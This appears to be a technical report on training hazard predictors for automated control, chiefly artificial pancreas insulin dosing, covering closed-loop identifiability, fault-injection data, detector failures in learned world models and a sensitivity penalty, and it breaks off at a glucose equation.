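# Training hazard predictors for safety-critical control on hazardous as well as normal data

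## What a hazard predictor does in a control loop

A hazard predictor is software that monitors an automatically controlled system and estimates whether it is heading for a dangerous state. The system may be a robot, the plasma in a fusion device, or an insulin pump and the person wearing it. A controller sends the system commands at regular intervals, and the predictor has to raise an alarm early enough for a person or another program to intervene. Engineers train many hazard predictors on recorded or simulated runs. Because working systems seldom fail, ordinary records contain few failures, so engineers often add runs that end in failure, most of them simulated.

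Much of the work on training with both hazardous and normal data concerns the artificial pancreas. It is also a convenient system for learning the ideas because it is slow, a handful of numbers describe it, and people roughly agree on what counts as danger.

### One control cycle

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that helps cells take up glucose from the blood. An artificial pancreas takes over part of the pancreas's work. *What is the pancreas?*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the control loop. A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid around the cells, a control algorithm turns the readings into dosing instructions, and a pump delivers insulin into the tissue under the skin. The patient is the fourth part of the loop, because food, exercise and metabolism keep changing the glucose level, and the next reading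 reflects these changes. Approved systems adjust the dose every 5 to 10 minutes, according to the review *Closed-loop therapy*.

In one cycle, the sensor might read 150 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood). The controller uses this reading and the recent doses to estimate the current blood glucose and the *insulin on board*, which is insulin that the pump has delivered and the body has not yet used up. The controller needs the second estimate because insulin works slowly. A patient at 150 mg/dL with a large dose still acting may not need another dose, while a patient with the same reading and no insulin on board may need one. The controller then sets an insulin rate and sends it to the pump, which delivers the insulin.

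The hazard predictor sits between those last two steps, after the controller has set the dose and before the pump delivers it. In *KnowSafe*, a system that both predicts hazards and corrects doses, Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) suggest placing the predictor inside the pump. Controllers now often run as phone apps and send their commands wirelessly, so a predictor in the pump can check each command after transmission and is harder to attack there. It needs access only to the controller's input readings and output doses, not to its internals. An earlier design by Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, also substitutes a corrected dose when the predictor finds one unsafe, before the pump can deliver the original.

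Both designs assume that the sensor readings are correct, or that a separate check has already caught the bad ones. This is a large assumption, because a false reading gives the controller and the predictor the same wrong input.

### States, control actions and regions

The *state* $x_t$ is the set of quantities that describe the system at control cycle $t$. For the artificial pancreas, these are blood glucose and insulin on board, often with their rates of change. The *control action* $u_t$ is the dose the controller sets in that cycle. After the pump delivers it, the system moves to a new state $x_{t+1}$. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and control actions over time, and a *trace* is one recorded or simulated run.

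In *KnowSafe*, Zhou and colleagues divide the possible states into three regions:

- the *target region*, with glucose between 120 and 150 mg/dL;
- the *unsafe region*, with glucose below 70 or above 180 mg/dL;
- the *possibly hazardous region*, which is everything else.

The outer limits follow ordinary clinical usage. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* gives 70 to 180 mg/dL as the normal range, with hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose) below it and hyperglycaemia (high blood glucose) above. A trajectory that enters the unsafe region is *hazardous*, and every other trajectory is *normal*. A count of hazards gives little idea of their severity, because a drop to 69 mg/dL, which the review classes as mild, counts the same as a drop to 45, which it classes as moderate.

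The 2021 paper by Zhou and colleagues defines the middle region by what the controller can still do. A state is possibly hazardous if at least one control action would bring the system back to safety, and the system will become unsafe without it. This definition is closer to what a predictor has to work out. A patient at 100 mg/dL may be close to hypoglycaemia if their glucose is falling and a large insulin dose is still acting, but is in no danger if their glucose is steady and they have little insulin on board. A glucose reading alone can't identify this region, because it depends on how the particular patient responds to insulin, which someone has to model or learn.

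Whether a control action is safe also depends on the circumstances. Under the rules in the 2021 paper, cutting insulin is unsafe when glucose is above target and rising while insulin on board is low and falling. The same cut is the right response when glucose is below target and falling and plenty of insulin is still active. Checking only that each dose is within a permitted range would pass both cases, so the predictor has to evaluate the state and the control action together.

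### From forecast to alarm

Some commercial insulin pumps already contain a simple hazard predictor. The US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases (NIDDK), in *Artificial Pancreas*, describes "threshold suspend" systems, which stop insulin once glucose drops to a preset level, and "predictive suspend" systems, which predict glucose levels and stop insulin before glucose gets too low. Neither system protects against high glucose, because neither can increase a dose.

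*KnowSafe* poses the general version of the task. At cycle $t$ a model takes the most recent states and control actions and forecasts the next $N$ states. The alarm $y_t$ then follows from a check of each forecast state against the unsafe region $\mathcal{X}_h$:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{x}_{t+i} \in \mathcal{X}_h \text{ for at least one } i \in \{1, \dots, N\} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

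The hat marks a forecast value, and $y_t = 1$ means the predictor raises an alarm. The estimated time left to act is the smallest $i$ that meets the condition, multiplied by the cycle length.

Suppose the forecast for the next four steps, five minutes apart, is 110, 95, 82 and 68 mg/dL. Only the fourth value is below the lower limit of 70, so the predictor raises an alarm 4 × 5 = 20 minutes before the predicted crossing. It would not have raised the alarm with a window of $N = 3$, which excludes the fourth value, or if the fourth value had been 71 instead of 68. An error of 3 mg/dL can therefore determine whether the predictor raises an alarm when the forecast is near the limit, though it hardly matters at 110.

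The fall in this example is steeper than a real one should be. In *KnowSafe*, Zhou and colleagues set the limit for plausible change at a drop of 5 mg/dL in five minutes. At that rate, a forecast that starts at 110 mg/dL at the first step reaches 70 at the ninth and falls below it at the tenth, 50 minutes ahead. A predictor with a 30-minute window would not raise an alarm yet. *KnowSafe* therefore uses two forecasts, of six cycles (30 minutes) and 24 cycles (two hours). The shorter forecast is more accurate, but the longer one leaves more time for a gentle correction.

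Checking a forecast against a region differs from anomaly detection, the more common approach to faults in control systems. An anomaly detector compares a model's prediction with the later sensor reading and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. By then the fault has already disturbed the system, and less time remains to correct it.

A model that forecasts future states, as in *KnowSafe*, is a *state predictor*. Together with the region check it makes a hazard predictor. The other way to build one is to train a *classifier*, which skips the forecast and outputs the hazard directly. The 2021 paper by Zhou and colleagues includes three classifiers for comparison: a decision tree and two kinds of neural network. The simplest form takes the current state and control action and estimates

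$$y_t = p\left(\exists\, t' \in [t, t_e] : x_{t'} \in \mathcal{X}_h \mid x_t, u_t\right)$$

which is the probability that the system will be in the unsafe region at some moment $t'$ between now and the end of the run, $t_e$. One of the networks, built for sequences, takes the last 30 minutes of readings and doses instead of a single moment.

Unlike a two-way classifier, a state predictor predicts when glucose will leave the safe range and in which direction. A simulated run in that paper lasts 150 cycles, or about twelve hours, so a positive output from the classifier early in the run might refer to a hazard ten minutes or ten hours away. Training the classifier on a fixed window of $N$ steps narrows this down but still doesn't give the time of crossing. The classifier also doesn't distinguish between glucose going too high and too low, which call for opposite corrections. Zhou and colleagues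 had to retrain theirs with the hazard types as separate classes to get that information. The unsafe region is also easy to change with a state predictor. A doctor who wants an alarm at 80 mg/dL changes one number, while a classifier would need new labels and new training.

A classifier has the advantage of being trained directly to predict whether a hazard will occur. A state predictor is trained to get glucose values right on average, and its worst errors can still be near the limit. Its inputs also stop at the current control action, although the state two hours from now depends on later doses too. Its forecast therefore assumes that the controller will act as controllers did in the training trajectories.

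### Missed hazards, false alarms and reaction time

A *false negative* is a real hazard that the predictor misses, and the *false negative rate* is the share of real hazards it misses. A *false positive* is an alarm in a normal case, and the *false positive rate* is the share of normal cases that trigger an alarm. Lowering a classifier's alarm threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. For example, a threshold of 30% probability catches more hazards than one of 70%, but it also wakes the patient with more false alarms.

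When the predictor misses a hazard, the patient stays in danger with neither a warning nor a correction. Too much insulin can cause a seizure, loss of consciousness or death, and too little leads to high glucose, which damages tissue and in extreme cases can also kill. False alarms are mostly less harmful than misses in a system that only beeps, but in one that corrects doses by itself they can create the hazard they warn of, or its opposite. The correction rule that Zhou and colleagues used in their 2021 experiments sets insulin to zero when the predicted hazard is low glucose and gives a fixed maximum dose when it is high glucose, so a false alarm for high glucose gives the maximum dose to someone who did not need it.

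The same paper proposes an *average risk* that combines the two errors in one number. It is the total glucose risk of all missed hazards and all new hazards caused by needless corrections, divided by the number of simulations. A false alarm that only disturbs the patient adds nothing to this average, so the average probably understates the harm of false alarms to people who may start to ignore them.

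Error rates also depend heavily on what counts as one case. In *KnowSafe*, a case is a whole trace, which is hazardous if glucose leaves the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL at any point. The 2021 paper counts both by moment and by simulation. Counting by moment uses a tolerance window, so an alarm is correct if a hazard follows within the window, and a hazard is missed if no alarm came in the window before it. Counting by simulation splits each trace at the moment the fault begins. The resulting rates can differ widely. On one simulator, the decision tree had a false positive rate of 0.08 by moment and 0.56 by simulation. A five-minute cycle repeats 288 times a day, so for a patient whose glucose is nearly always in range, a false positive rate of 1% per cycle means about three false alarms a day.

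*Reaction time* is the time between an alarm and the hazard it predicts. It differs from the estimated time left, which the predictor computes at the time of the alarm. If glucose in the worked example had dropped below 70 after 15 minutes, the reaction time would have been 15 minutes, compared with the estimate of 20. Researchers can measure reaction time only afterwards, in runs where nobody intervened and the hazard occurred.

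The reaction time needed depends on the system. A robot may need a fraction of a second. The review *Closed-loop systems* points out that insulin delivered under the skin takes time to reach the bloodstream, and a pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. If a lot of insulin is still active, stopping the pump 20 minutes before predicted hypoglycaemia may be too late to prevent it, though a warning then still gives the patient time to eat something sweet. In the 2021 paper's simulations, about three hours passed on average between a fault and the resulting hazard, so the alarm could usually come much earlier.

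### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

Both papers by Zhou and colleagues use "adversarial training" differently from most machine-learning researchers. In *KnowSafe*, it is the heading of a passage about training on both normal and hazardous data. In the 2021 paper, it means corrupting the controller's variables in a simulation, a technique called fault injection, and learning from the resulting traces. In machine learning generally, it means slightly altering a model's inputs in the direction that most increases its error, and training the model to give the right answer anyway.

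The two procedures change different things. Corrupting the controller so that it overdoses the simulated patient makes the patient's glucose fall to 50 mg/dL, which adds a new hazardous trajectory to the training set. Changing a reading from 82 to 80 to confuse the predictor alters only the input, so the patient's condition and the correct answer stay the same. The supposed attacker is inside the controller in the first case and between the sensor and the predictor in the second. A predictor could do well against one procedure and badly against the other. Zhou and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that slight perturbations of the input can make neural-network classifiers go wrong, and they treat this as a separate matter from the injected faults.

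In this report, *fault-injection training* means training on traces produced by fault injection, and *perturbation training* means training on inputs altered slightly to raise the model's error.

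## Why normal data alone can mislead a predictor

A working controller keeps failures rare in its own records, and it also limits which actions are recorded near danger, because it takes only those that lead away from it. For example, a patient's glucose might drift down to 80 mg/dL hundreds of times in a year, and the controller cuts the insulin each time. The records then contain many readings near 80 but almost none that show what a large dose does at that level.

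A model trained on these records may forecast glucose well while the controller works. But a hazard predictor must be accurate when the controller fails, for example when a fault makes it give that large dose. The forecast then depends on what the model has learned about the dose's effect, and the records contain very little information about that effect because dose and glucose always changed together.

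### A worked example

Let the state be a single number $x$, the distance from the target, and let the true system be

$$x' = x + u$$

where $x'$ is the state one cycle later and $u$ is the control action. With no control action, the state stays where it is. The controller always sets $u = -0.5x$, which halves the distance in every cycle.

An engineer who doesn't know the system fits the model $x' = ax + bu$ to the records. The right answer is $a = 1$, $b = 1$. But $u$ equals $-0.5x$ in every record, so the model's prediction reduces to $(a - 0.5b)x$, and the fit is perfect whenever

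$$a - 0.5b = 0.5.$$

Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation. One of them is $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$, a model in which the state returns to the target by itself and the control action has no effect.

The pairs give different predictions only when the controller fails. Suppose the state is at 8 and the unsafe region begins 10 away from the target on either side. The next state is then:

| Model | Controller works ($u = -4$) | Control lost ($u = 0$) | Control reversed ($u = +4$) |
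|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$, $b = 1$ (true) | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $a = 0.4$, $b = -0.2$ | 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| $a = 0$, $b = -1$ | 4 | 0 | −4 |

If a fault sets $u$ to 0, the true state stays at 8, while the model with $b = 0$ predicts 4, then 2, then 1, wrongly predicting a return to safety. If a fault reverses the control action, the system enters the unsafe region within one cycle, and none of the three wrong models would trigger an alarm. A fitting program that breaks ties by choosing the smallest coefficients, a common default, finds $a = 0.4$, $b = -0.2$, a model in which the control action pushes the state the wrong way.

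More records of the same kind don't help, and neither does a larger model. Random disturbances don't help either, because when they change $x$, the controller adjusts $u$ to match and the ratio between the two stays at −0.5.

### Identifying a system under feedback

By the 1970s, control engineers were studying how feedback affects *system identification*, the task of estimating a system's equations from its inputs and outputs. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give an example of the same form as the one above, with random noise added. If the controller multiplies the state by a fixed gain $g$, then raising $b$ by any amount $\gamma$ and lowering $a$ by $\gamma g$ leaves the fit unchanged. They point out that knowing $g$ does not help determine $a$ and $b$, even though the engineer then knows exactly how the controller behaves. Knowing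 $a$ does help, because an engineer who knows that the state stays constant without control can set $a = 1$ in the equation above and get $b = 1$.

Nobody can detect the problem afterwards from the same records. For a fixed linear controller with no noise of its own, Gustavsson and colleagues construct a family of different systems whose inputs and outputs are related in exactly the same way while the controller runs. A low error on unseen normal traces is therefore no evidence that a hazard predictor has the effect of the control action right. All four models in the table, for example, would get the same score on such a test.

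What the records lack is *persistent excitation*. Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković, in *Informative data*, define it for a vector of signals $\varphi_t$ by the condition

$$\bar{E}\left[\varphi_t \varphi_t^{\top}\right] \succ 0$$

where $\bar{E}$ is a long-run average and $\succ 0$ means that the resulting matrix is positive definite. In plain terms, no fixed weighted sum of the signals is zero all the time. In the example $\varphi_t = (x_t, u_t)$, and the sum $0.5x_t + u_t$ is always zero, so the condition fails. If the controller adds a small random amount $w_t$ to each action, the same sum equals $w_t$. The condition then holds, and only $a = 1$, $b = 1$ fits.

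A single signal is sufficiently rich of order $n$ if the vector of its last $n$ values meets the condition. A nonzero constant has order one and a sine wave has order two. Models with more coefficients generally need a richer signal.

Switching between controller settings is an alternative to random additions. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that it works, and that two settings are enough for a system with one input and one output. Pelckmans (2010) works through the calculation for two gains in lecture slides. In the example, suppose the controller uses a gain of −0.5 on some days and −0.25 on others. The records then give two equations, $a - 0.5b = 0.5$ and $a - 0.25b = 0.75$, and their only solution is $a = 1$, $b = 1$. Both settings bring the state back to the target, so the engineer learns the effect of control without any failures.

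Even one fixed controller can be enough if it is complex enough. For a system as simple as the example, Gevers and colleagues' theorem requires only that the controller also use the previous reading, as long as random disturbances keep moving the state. When a controller is too simple, the theorem gives exactly how rich an outside signal has to be to make up the difference. In the example that is order one, so holding the system at a constant target other than zero would do. (This works only because the model has no unknown constant term.)

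The complete failure in the example is therefore an extreme case. Artificial pancreas controllers take account of earlier doses as well as the current reading, so their records probably contain some information about the effect of insulin. It is unclear how much a neural network would learn from it, because the theorems assume linear systems and unlimited data. Gustavsson and colleagues note that feedback normally reduces the variation in the output, and so the information in the data. They also think the usual comparison is unfair to feedback, because an experiment with feedback is not necessarily worse than one without it if both may vary the output by the same amount. Their rule of thumb is to control the system as tightly as possible and then add a disturbance until the output varies as much as the operators can accept.

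Deliberately adding variation can disturb the system, though. In a robot experiment in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), the robot strayed much further from its intended path when the added signal had a standard deviation of 50 rather than 10. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) addresses experiments with a limit on how far the output may be disturbed, and proves that for a class of linear systems, a bounded probing signal is sufficient if it is persistently exciting of high enough order. Whether a tolerable signal provides enough information in a reasonable time depends on the system, and for a patient on insulin the tolerable range is narrow.

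### The same problem with meals and insulin

People with diabetes usually take a large dose of insulin, called a bolus, when they eat, matched to the carbohydrate in the meal. The insulin input therefore depends on the carbohydrate input, much as a controller's action depends on the state. Suppose each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 4 mg/dL, each unit of insulin lowers it by 40 mg/dL, and the patient takes one unit for every 12 grams. A 12-gram snack and its insulin then raise glucose by 48 − 40 = 8 mg/dL. A model that ignores the food and predicts that each unit of insulin *raises* glucose by 8 mg/dL fits these records perfectly.

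*The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* reports that black-box algorithms often learn the combined effect of meals and insulin, and that many of these models associate insulin with a rise in glucose. A hazard predictor with this error would predict that an insulin overdose reduces the risk of low glucose.

The paper examines glucose models with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* advises caution with such explanations, because an input's estimated importance can depend on its correlation with the others. A more direct check is to change only the dose in the model's input and see which way the forecast moves. This checks only the direction of the effect, so a model can pass and still badly misestimate its size.

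Here too, varied actions solve the problem without harming the patient. *Identification of individualised empirical models of carbohydrate and insulin effects* (Maran, 2014) used records in which meals and boluses were separated in time, which was enough to determine the effect of each uniquely. Ordinary patient records rarely have that separation, and treatment can also hide a hazard that was developing.

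### A robot that never collided

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, studied the problem in *world models* that learn from camera images. A world model predicts how a system will respond to an action. Theirs are neural networks that compress each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predict the next latent state from the current one and the control action.

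The main test case is a simulated vehicle that moves at a constant 1 m/s and can only steer. The unsafe region is a disk-shaped obstacle with a radius of 0.4 m in the middle of the area. The training data came from both expert and random steering and included only trajectories without a collision. These data were densest near the obstacle, so a simple check of coverage would not have revealed a problem. But the steering there varied little, because trajectories in which the vehicle steered the wrong way ended in a collision and were excluded.

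The trained model predicted the recorded trajectories accurately. Yu and colleagues calculated how much its predicted next state changed with a small change in the control action. The predicted response to steering was weak in both the sparsely covered outer area and the densely covered area around the obstacle, even though a given steering rate turns the real vehicle by the same amount everywhere. They then fed images of the true outcomes through the same network to compare the true and predicted responses on the same scale. The model underestimated the response near the obstacle even for small changes in steering, and the gap grew as the changes got larger.

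This also undermines a common safeguard. Many systems include a detector for *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. If the model can't be trusted for an unfamiliar action, the detector should at least flag that action as unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues tested three detectors on steering that moved further and further from the recorded actions:

- A nearest-neighbour detector measures how far the predicted next state is from those predicted for the training data. Its average score stayed below the alarm threshold over the whole range.
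- An ensemble detector measures the disagreement among ten separately trained predictors. For some samples the disagreement fell as the steering became stranger, because all ten shared the same error.
- A flow-matching detector uses a network that learns to map familiar predictions onto a standard bell-shaped distribution, and scores a new prediction by how far from the centre it ends up. It responded best but still accepted some dangerous steering.

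Each detector had a threshold set to accept at least 90% of familiar inputs. This calibration limits false alarms, but it does not guarantee that the detectors will reject any unfamiliar inputs.

### When a detector accepts a wrong prediction

Proposition 1 in the paper gives conditions under which this must happen. Take a situation with a recorded control action $u^*$, and consider another action at distance $d$ from it. Suppose that, for every available action with $d < r$,

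- the true next state moves by at least $m d$;
- the predicted next state moves by at most $L_F d$, with $L_F < m$.

Suppose also that the detector's score changes by at most $K$ for each unit of change in the predicted state. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the model's error at $u^*$, and let $\gamma$ be the margin by which the score at $u^*$ is below the threshold. Then the detector accepts every action that satisfies

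$$\frac{E + \varepsilon_0}{m - L_F} < d \le \min\left\{ r, \frac{\gamma}{K L_F} \right\}$$

although the prediction error for that action is greater than $E$.

The proof is short. The score rises by at most $K L_F d$, which is within the margin $\gamma$ as long as $d \le \gamma / (K L_F)$. The true outcome and the prediction move apart by at least $(m - L_F)d$. The original error can cancel at most $\varepsilon_0$ of this gap, so the remaining error is at least $(m - L_F)d - \varepsilon_0$.

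With $m = 1$ and $L_F = 0.2$, the model reproduces at most a fifth of the true response. Suppose the starting error is 0.05, the error threshold $E$ is 0.3, the margin is 0.2, and $K = r = 1$. The lower limit is then 0.35 / 0.8 ≈ 0.44, and the upper limit is the smaller of 1 and 0.2 / 0.2, so it is 1. The detector accepts every available action between about 0.44 and 1.0 away from the recorded one, even though the error exceeds 0.3. At $d = 0.8$, the score rises by at most 0.16, which is within the margin, while the error is at least 0.59.

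A smaller starting error widens the range, so accuracy on the recorded actions doesn't prevent this failure. A more responsive model narrows the range, which disappears with these numbers once $L_F$ reaches about 0.36. The detector may still fail beyond that point, but the proposition no longer proves that it must. In the extreme case, a linear model with $b = 0$, the prediction never changes with the control action, so a detector that uses only the prediction can't respond to the action at all.

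The result is weaker for detectors that also take the control action as a direct input, such as the ensemble and flow-matching detectors. If the score can also change by up to 1 for each unit of change in the action, the upper limit in the example drops to 0.2 / 1.2 ≈ 0.17, which is below the lower limit, so nothing follows from the proposition. This may partly explain why those detectors responded more than the nearest-neighbour one. A high prediction error also does not necessarily mean a collision, so some of the accepted actions may be harmless.

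### The remedy and its results

Yu and colleagues changed the training and added no failures to the data. They introduced a penalty that applies when the model's response to the control action is too weak:

$$\text{penalty} = \text{average over } t \text{ of } \max(0,\ g - s_t), \qquad s_t = \sum_{i,j} \left( \frac{\partial \hat{z}_{t+1}^{(i)}}{\partial u_t^{(j)}} \right)^2$$

Here $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ is the next latent state the model predicts, and $s_t$ is the sum of the squared responses of each component $i$ of that state to a small change in each component $j$ of the control action $u_t$. The penalty is zero once $s_t$ reaches the target $g$. It applies only to the training data with the closest neighbours (30% of the data in the vehicle test), because forcing a strong response where data are sparse could make the predictions worse.

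The penalty constrains the size of the response but not its direction. In the linear example, requiring $b$ to have a magnitude of at least 1 would exclude the model with $b = 0$ but allow $a = 0$, $b = -1$, which has the effect of control backwards. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They want unfamiliar actions to produce unfamiliar predictions so that a detector can reject them, but the predictions may still be wrong.

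This was tested with a *safety filter*, which replaces a proposed action if the detector flags it. The proposed actions came from a random controller. One test used the simulated vehicle, and another used a real four-legged robot with a model trained on 60 minutes of driving without collisions. The table gives the share of runs without a collision.

| Test | Detector | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
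|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle | Nearest neighbour | 60% | 80% |
| | Flow matching | 91% | 96% |
| | Ensemble | 38% | 44% |
| Real robot | Nearest neighbour | 24% | 38% |
| | Flow matching | 90% | 100% |
| | Ensemble | 15% | 75% |

The penalty did better in all six comparisons, but the evidence isn't equally strong in each. The vehicle figures come from 200 runs each. The paper reports 50 runs for the robot, so the flow-matching result is five collisions against none, which could be luck. The largest gain, from 15% to 75%, is harder to judge because neither percentage is a whole number of runs out of 50.

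In a third test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 runs, an imperfect controller failed 24.3% of the time without a filter, 19.6% with a filter built on the ordinary model and 15.0% with one built on the penalised model. When the controller had also learned inside the world model, the penalty reduced failures from 11.8% to 4.7%, though unfinished runs rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. With a more permissive threshold, the penalised model had fewer failures (8.5%) and fewer unfinished runs (0.7%) than the ordinary one. But the benefit depends on tuning, as raising the target $g$ from 8 to 12 brought failures back up to 12.8%, no better than ordinary training.

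These results are good evidence that a weak response to control is a real problem and that reducing it makes filters safer. They are weaker evidence on whether hazardous data helps, because no comparison includes a model trained with the collisions left in the data. That model might have done better than the penalised one, or the penalty might have made the collision data unnecessary.

### Varied actions or bad outcomes

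The linear example went wrong because the records contained only one action for each state. Recording data under two controller settings fixed this, and neither setting led to danger. So when hazardous trajectories improve a predictor, much of the benefit may come from their unusual actions, whether or not the run ends badly. Fault injection usually changes both the actions and the outcome. An experiment could separate their effects by training one predictor on faults that someone corrected before the hazard and another on the same faults left to run, using equal numbers of traces.

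If variety in the actions matters most, near misses and recoveries should supply some of it. Suppose the controller drops out for one cycle at $x = 8$ and then resumes. The state goes 8, 8, 4, 2 and never reaches the unsafe region. The single step with $u = 0$ gives $a = 1$, and any later step then gives $b = 1$. Real data are noisy, so one lapse would not be enough, and in a slow system each lapse has to last long enough to have a visible effect. A pump that stops for five minutes would hardly affect the glucose readings. Data from a recovery also include the wrong action only until someone steps in, so they cover the beginning of a long fault but not what follows.

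Near misses cannot include states from which the hazard is unavoidable. The simulated vehicle in Yu and colleagues' study can turn at up to 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest circle has a radius of 0.8 m. If it is heading straight for the centre of the obstacle from less than about 0.9 m away, it will collide however it steers. The random steering in the training data didn't fill this gap, because discarding the collisions also discarded the steering that caused them. I expect near misses to be most useful in slow systems such as glucose control, where hours may pass between a wrong action and the hazard, and least useful in fast ones.

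A trusted physical model can fill some of the gaps. The equation for the vehicle's heading is known and holds everywhere, so a predictor with that equation built in could not have lost its response near the obstacle. But the physical model has to be accurate. Suppose the engineer in the linear example assumes $a = 0.9$ when the true value is 1. Fitting the records then gives $b = 0.8$, which looks reasonable. After a fault that sets $u$ to 0, this model predicts that the state will fall from 8 to below 3 within ten cycles, while the true state stays at 8. Knowing only the direction of an effect helps even less. Requiring $b$ to be positive excludes the worst models in the table but leaves infinitely many others.

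Some things can be learned only from systems that have entered the unsafe region, unless someone already has a reliable model of it. The clearest case is a system that behaves differently there. A skidding car responds differently to the steering wheel, and data collected while the tyres grip won't show how, however varied the steering. Suppose the system in the linear example follows $x' = 1.2x + 0.5u$ beyond 10. A model that is perfect inside the safe region predicts that the usual controller will bring the state from 12 to 6 in one cycle. The state actually goes to 11.4, then 10.8, then 10.3, and returns to the safe region only in the fourth cycle.

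A state predictor trained only on normal data can often still raise the alarm correctly, because it only has to forecast the system up to the moment it crosses the limit, and everything before then is on the safe side. Hazardous data matters for judging how severe the hazard will be and whether a late correction can still work. It also matters if the system's behaviour starts to change before the limit, which is possible wherever people set the limit by convention, as with the 70 mg/dL limit for low blood glucose. A classifier needs hazardous trajectories because, if every training example is normal, it can get a perfect score by never raising an alarm.

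## Where hazardous training data come from

Few records of real failures are in a form that a predictor can learn from. In *KnowSafe*, Zhou and colleagues count 92 FDA recalls and 2.73 million adverse event reports for artificial pancreas systems over about a decade. Training needs the readings and doses from every cycle before the event, which a report written afterwards will usually lack. Public data sets do have the readings. The OpenAPS Data Commons holds more than 46,000 days of records from people who use open-source insulin systems, but Zhou and colleagues could not test hazard prediction on it because it rarely includes hazards.

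"Hazard" must mean something narrower here than glucose outside 70 to 180 mg/dL, because glucose is often outside that range. *Generation of Individualized Synthetic Data for Augmentation* (Noguer, Contreras and colleagues, 2022) used records from sixteen people with type 1 diabetes, who spent between 25% and 60% of their time above 180. Ordinary records lack cases where glucose leaves the range because the controller did something wrong.

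### Fault injection

Fault injection produces hazardous cases in simulation. An engineer chooses a variable in the controller, a way to corrupt it, a start time and a duration, then runs the controller with a simulated patient in a closed loop. The result is an ordinary trace, with a state and a control action for every cycle, plus the exact time the fault began.

In *KnowSafe*, Zhou and colleagues corrupted two variables, the glucose reading that the controller uses and the insulin rate that it sends to the pump:

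| Fault type | Glucose reading (mg/dL) | Insulin rate | Runs per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | repeats an old value | repeats an old value | 126 |
| Add | +32 or +64 | +0.5 or +1 | 252 |
| Subtract | −32 or −64 | −0.5 or −1 | 252 |
| Maximum | 175 | 2 | 126 |
| Minimum | 80 | 0 | 126 |

Each fault value is simulated with every combination of 3 start times, 3 durations and 7 initial glucose values, which makes 63 runs. There are 14 fault values, seven for each of two variables, so each patient gets 63 × 14 = 882 runs. Twenty simulated patients bring the total to 17,640 runs of 12.5 hours each, or about 25 years of simulated time.

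Suppose a patient starts the night at 120 mg/dL, and two hours later the fault adds 64 mg/dL to the reading for an hour. The controller receives about 184 and doses for that, although the true level is still near 120. When the fault ends, the controller gets correct readings and can stop the pump, but glucose keeps falling because the extra insulin is already in the body. The predictor trains on the true glucose values, because Zhou and colleagues assume that its own readings are accurate. The trace therefore shows the effect of a large dose at a glucose level that doesn't require one.

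The corrupted values stay within the ranges that the controller accepts, so a simple range check would not catch them. Zhou and colleagues also matched the faults to recalls and reported security flaws, including pumps that stopped delivering insulin and software that an attacker could reach wirelessly. Each type of fault is therefore plausible, but the proportions come from the grid, and real faults are unlikely to follow them. Six of the 14 values push the controller towards too much insulin, six towards too little, and two hold a value that could push it either way. Each patient gets 378 runs of the first kind, 378 of the second and 126 of the third.

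The injected faults led to hazards in 6,545 of the 17,640 runs (37.1%). One simulator had 3,230 hazardous runs out of 8,820 (36.6%), and the other had 3,315 out of 8,820 (37.6%). The paper prints 38.3% for the first simulator, which doesn't match its own counts. The remaining 11,095 runs had a fault but a safe outcome, so training on them alone could show how much a predictor gains from unusual actions without bad outcomes.

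The earlier 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues also used 882 runs per patient and gives more detail on which faults led to hazards. On the simulator they analysed most closely, the controller was most vulnerable to faults that set the insulin rate or the glucose reading to its maximum. It handled faults that lowered one of these values by flipping a bit better, because it could deliver the missing insulin after the fault ended but could not remove excess insulin. A grid with equal numbers of both kinds of fault can therefore produce an unbalanced set of hazards.

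The share of runs that became hazardous varied even more between patients than between faults. Among the ten patients on that simulator, it ranged from 6.7% to 92.4%, or from about 59 to 815 of each patient's 882 runs. Pooling the patients' data therefore produces a training set whose hazardous runs come mostly from the vulnerable patients. Training a separate model for each patient, as in *KnowSafe*, leaves the most resilient patient's model with few hazardous runs to learn from.

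In 7.1% of the hazardous runs in the 2021 paper, the hazard came before the fault. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the control algorithm was inadequate. Some of those patients may also have started with blood glucose that was too high, since initial values went up to 200 mg/dL. A hazard predictor can still learn from these runs, because it has to warn of a hazard whatever the cause, but it would be wrong to label their hazards as effects of the fault.

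### The simulated patients

The simulation combines a fault with a set of equations that calculate the next glucose level from each dose. Any error in these equations carries over into every hazardous trajectory.

Zhou and colleagues used two patient simulators in both papers, with ten patient profiles from each. Glucosym contains models of ten real adults with type 1 diabetes. The UVA-Padova simulator contains 30 virtual patients and adds noise to the sensor readings. The FDA accepts it for testing artificial pancreas systems before clinical trials. In the 2021 paper, Glucosym ran with OpenAPS, an open-source controller, and UVA-Padova ran with Basal-Bolus, a simpler one. A difference between the two simulators' results could therefore come from the patients, the noise or the controller.

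One of the comparison monitors in that paper uses a glucose equation that shows how an overdose becomes a hazard:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -\left(S + I(t)\right)G(t) + P + R(t)$$

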